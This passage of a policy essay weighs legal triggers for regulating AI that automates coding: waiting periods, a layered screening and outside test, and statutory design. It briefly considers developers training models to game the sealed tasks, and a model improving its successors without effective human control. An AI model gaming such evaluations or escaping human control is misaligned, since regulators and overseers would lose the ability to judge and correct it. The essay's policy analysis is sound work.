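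Even these figures overstate the delay, as Häggström recognizes, because they assume that no progress happens during a wait. Researchers would keep working with the previous model, so a 90-day wait would delay the next generation by less than 90 days. If the previous model was already close to the automated coder milestone, the delay might be very small.

Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI makes a related criticism in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He thinks nothing in the proposal would prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically. A waiting period limits how soon a company can use each improvement, but he is right that it doesn't limit how large the improvement is.

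Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to regulating models one at a time. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so companies might continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". This objection applies more strongly to the blocking power than to the wait, which doesn't certify anything. It would also apply to a coding test if a low score certified the model as safe.

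Other critics worry about who would be in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the large companies to write rules that keep competitors out. Hot Air argues that the outside evaluators come from the same circles as Anthropic and couldn't judge its rivals fairly. The article claims much more than its evidence supports, although truly independent testers are scarce.

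David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made a more practical objection in August, before Amodei proposed the wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compared federal approval of models to the department of motor vehicles, with every model queuing for its test. A fixed waiting period largely avoids such a queue because it ends on a known date, whether or not the government has done its work. The queue would return if an agency could extend the period indefinitely.

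People who take the risks seriously can share this distrust. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who notes that broad rulemaking and emergency powers are the ones a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. The government can also interrupt a company's business without an AI law. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export restrictions cut off access to two of Anthropic's models on June 12 and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

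Both groups of critics have a reason to want the law to spell out the agency's discretion. Congress could set the wait at 90 days and let the agency extend it once, to 180 days, if it publishes its reasons. People who want a much longer wait would have a specific number to dispute, and companies would know the longest they might have to wait. Hot Air also objects that an American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. No wording would resolve that objection, which applies to every trigger here, including a coding test.

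### A layered trigger

American merger law has combined a proxy, a waiting period and a closer look for about fifty years. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies that plan a merger above a certain value must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials are worried and demand more documents, which extends the wait. Officials must persuade a court to block the deal. Only a few percent of mergers get the longer review. The value that triggers a notification rises automatically with the size of the economy.

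A coding law could use the same idea. The design below is an illustration with invented numbers:

1. The scope rule covers any company that spends at least $500 million a year on AI research, including the cost of running AI to do that research. The company has to keep records. For 30 days after it finishes training a new model, it cannot let that model change code or start experiments in the projects that produce its future models.
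2. During those 30 days, the company gives the model a screening test of short tasks that a computer can grade, using its own best harness. If the model scores 60% or more, the company must report the result and submit the model to an outside test on sealed, month-long tasks. The wait continues during the outside test, up to a total of 120 days.
3. If the outside test and the company's own records both indicate that the model can replace its engineers, the Commerce Department issues a written finding. That starts the heavier duty, for example a ban on training more capable models until the company has met certain safety requirements.

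The scope rule restricts where the model can work, so nobody has to decide whether a task counts as "research on future models". An inspector can check compliance from the list of projects the model has permission to change. Safety researchers could have a separate copy of the code. The rule would still stop some harmless work. A company could also try to move valuable research to a project outside the list, so the agency would have to review the list regularly.

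The screening test saves money. If covered companies train 30 models a year for their own research, and one outside test costs about $2 million in computing, testing them all would cost $60 million. If only ten models reach 60% on the screening test, the cost falls to $20 million.

Adding a layer also reduces false alarms but increases missed crossings, because both tests have to flag a model. Suppose the two tests make independent mistakes, and that the screening test flags 95% of models over the line while the outside test detects 80%. Together they detect 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. If the screening test flags 30% of models below the line and the outside test wrongly confirms 5%, only 1.5% of those models get a wrong finding.

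The bar for the screening test should therefore be low. The agency also gets another chance if a company's next model is over the threshold too, and the probability that both models go undetected is about 6%. That figure doesn't apply to a company that the scope rule misses, because nobody would test its models.

### Statute, rules and technical annex

The tasks in this design might go out of date after only a year, but Congress might not revisit the law for ten.

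| Where | What it would contain | Who updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The law's purpose; the duties and maximum penalties; the longest wait; who makes the finding and who has to prove what; which duties survive if a court rejects the test | Congress, after a review every two years |
| Agency rules | The spending line; the kinds of projects that the wait covers; the screening score; the pass rate and margin of error for the outside test; the method for choosing and retiring tasks | Commerce Department, after public comment; the spending line every year |
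| Technical annex | The tasks, codebase and software versions; the grading guide; the engineers' results; the price of computing and the hourly wage | CAISI, every year, by the method in the rules |

The spending threshold could reasonably go in either the statute or the rules. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* mentions an early critic of the FRONTIER Act who objected that the regulator could move the thresholds. To address this, Congress could set the initial threshold at $500 million and let the Commerce Department move it only between $100 million and $1 billion. The department could then adjust for falling prices, but it couldn't lower the threshold enough to cover every startup.

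The annex raises a legal problem, because an agency can't require companies to pass "the latest version" of somebody's task suite. When a federal rule incorporates an outside document, it covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved, not later revisions. If the agency writes the annex itself, each change will normally need public notice and a round of comments, which is awkward when the tasks are sealed. Congress can create a faster procedure, but it has to do so expressly. For instance, it could let CAISI replace the tasks after 30 days' notice, as long as an outside expert confirmed that CAISI had followed the published method. Under the European procedure, the Commission can change its annex without new legislation, but elected politicians keep a veto.

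Congress would also have to decide whether states could run their own tests. Amodei wants any federal law to be a floor that states can exceed, according to the extracts in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That seems sensible for the duties a law imposes, but it would be better if every state used the federal annex to measure models. Otherwise the same model could count as a superhuman coder in California but not in New York.

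### Testing the design on difficult cases

A company could download an open model and improve it quickly with clever training, using only 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the compute thresholds in California, New York and the EU. The layered design might still cover this company, because automating its coding means paying to run the AI. Under the original definition, a company with 100 research engineers needs 3,000 agents, which would cost about $263 million to run all year at $10 an hour each. That cost can be no more than 5% of the company's compute budget, so the budget must be at least about $5.3 billion, far above the $500 million threshold.

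The same calculation shows when the scope rule would fail. At $1 an hour, the company's compute budget could be as low as $526 million, barely over the spending line. At 50 cents, it could be $263 million, and the rule would not cover the company. The spending line therefore has to fall as AI gets cheaper to run.

The Commerce Department could also have a power like the Commission's to designate a smaller company, perhaps when one of its public models scores above 60% on the screening test. A small company that told nobody about its model would still escape, unless an employee reported it.

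Suppose a model excels only on the listed tasks because its developer has practiced on the published examples, and it scores 75% on the screening test. A law that imposed a pause at 60% would stop the company by mistake. Under the layered design, the model goes to the outside test and scores 30% on an unfamiliar codebase. The company loses some time and the cost of one test, which is a tolerable burden.

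A more thorough developer might train its model on thousands of month-long tasks much like the sealed ones. The model could then pass both tests and still be poor at the company's real work. Requiring evidence from the company's records as well guards against this. If the model had completed hardly any of the company's own projects without an engineer, the department should not issue a finding. A company that wanted to avoid a finding could keep engineers nominally involved in every project, so the department would need the power to choose a few finished projects and have the model redo them alone.

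The task suite might also become saturated, with nearly every new model scoring close to 100%. For the screening test, this would mainly add cost, because all 30 models would go on to the outside test and the yearly bill would return to $60 million until CAISI replaced the tasks.

Saturation of the outside test is harder to interpret. It makes a suite useless for ranking models, but a trigger only needs to separate models above the line from models below it. The test still works if every company's model can do the month-long tasks because every company now has a superhuman coder, but not if the tasks leaked or were always easier than an engineer's job. CAISI could distinguish these cases by giving the models a few new tasks from a different codebase and comparing their scores with those of human engineers.

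The agency should not make each new suite harder just because the models passed the old one, since no company would ever cross a bar that rose every year. Tying the bar to the engineers' performance would prevent this. The law should also keep the old tasks and existing findings in force until the agency replaces them, so that a late update doesn't release anyone from a duty.

### Should heavier consequences require a more exact test?

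In the layered design, the test must be more exact as the consequence gets heavier. A loose phrase may therefore be enough to trigger a duty to report, but not a pause.

The obvious objection is that the principle protects companies most when the danger is greatest. It is close to Judge Miller's complaint in the airbag case, that waiting for a better test delays the protection. There is a simple calculation behind this worry. Let C be the cost of imposing the duty by mistake, and H the harm from failing to impose it when the danger is real. A government that wanted to minimize the expected loss would act when the probability of danger is above:

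C / (C + H)

If a mistaken pause costs $5 billion and a missed crossing does $45 billion of harm, the government should act when the probability of a crossing is above 10%. That threshold falls as the possible harm grows.

This is a good argument against demanding near-certainty, but a law can be both exact and cautious. It could ban further training once a model scores 60% on a named set of tasks, well before anyone could be sure that the model matches the best engineer. The company would know what to expect, and the government wouldn't have to wait for proof of danger.

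A test can include a number and still be inexact. The $1 billion damage threshold in Anthropic's draft bill is precise, but somebody has to predict the damage, and experts could disagree about that by a factor of a thousand. Amodei's waiting period could be much more exact, without measuring any ability, if it covered every new model above a fixed size. When the legal consequence is severe, a clear trigger that is only loosely related to coding may be better than a vague one that describes the danger perfectly.

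The principle needs an exception for emergencies. Under American mining law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order miners out of the affected area, even though no regulation lists every such danger. The order covers only that area, and the mine's operator can challenge it. An AI law could similarly allow a 30-day emergency halt on a looser standard, such as strong evidence that a model is improving its successors without effective human control. To extend the halt, the government would have to meet the exact test.
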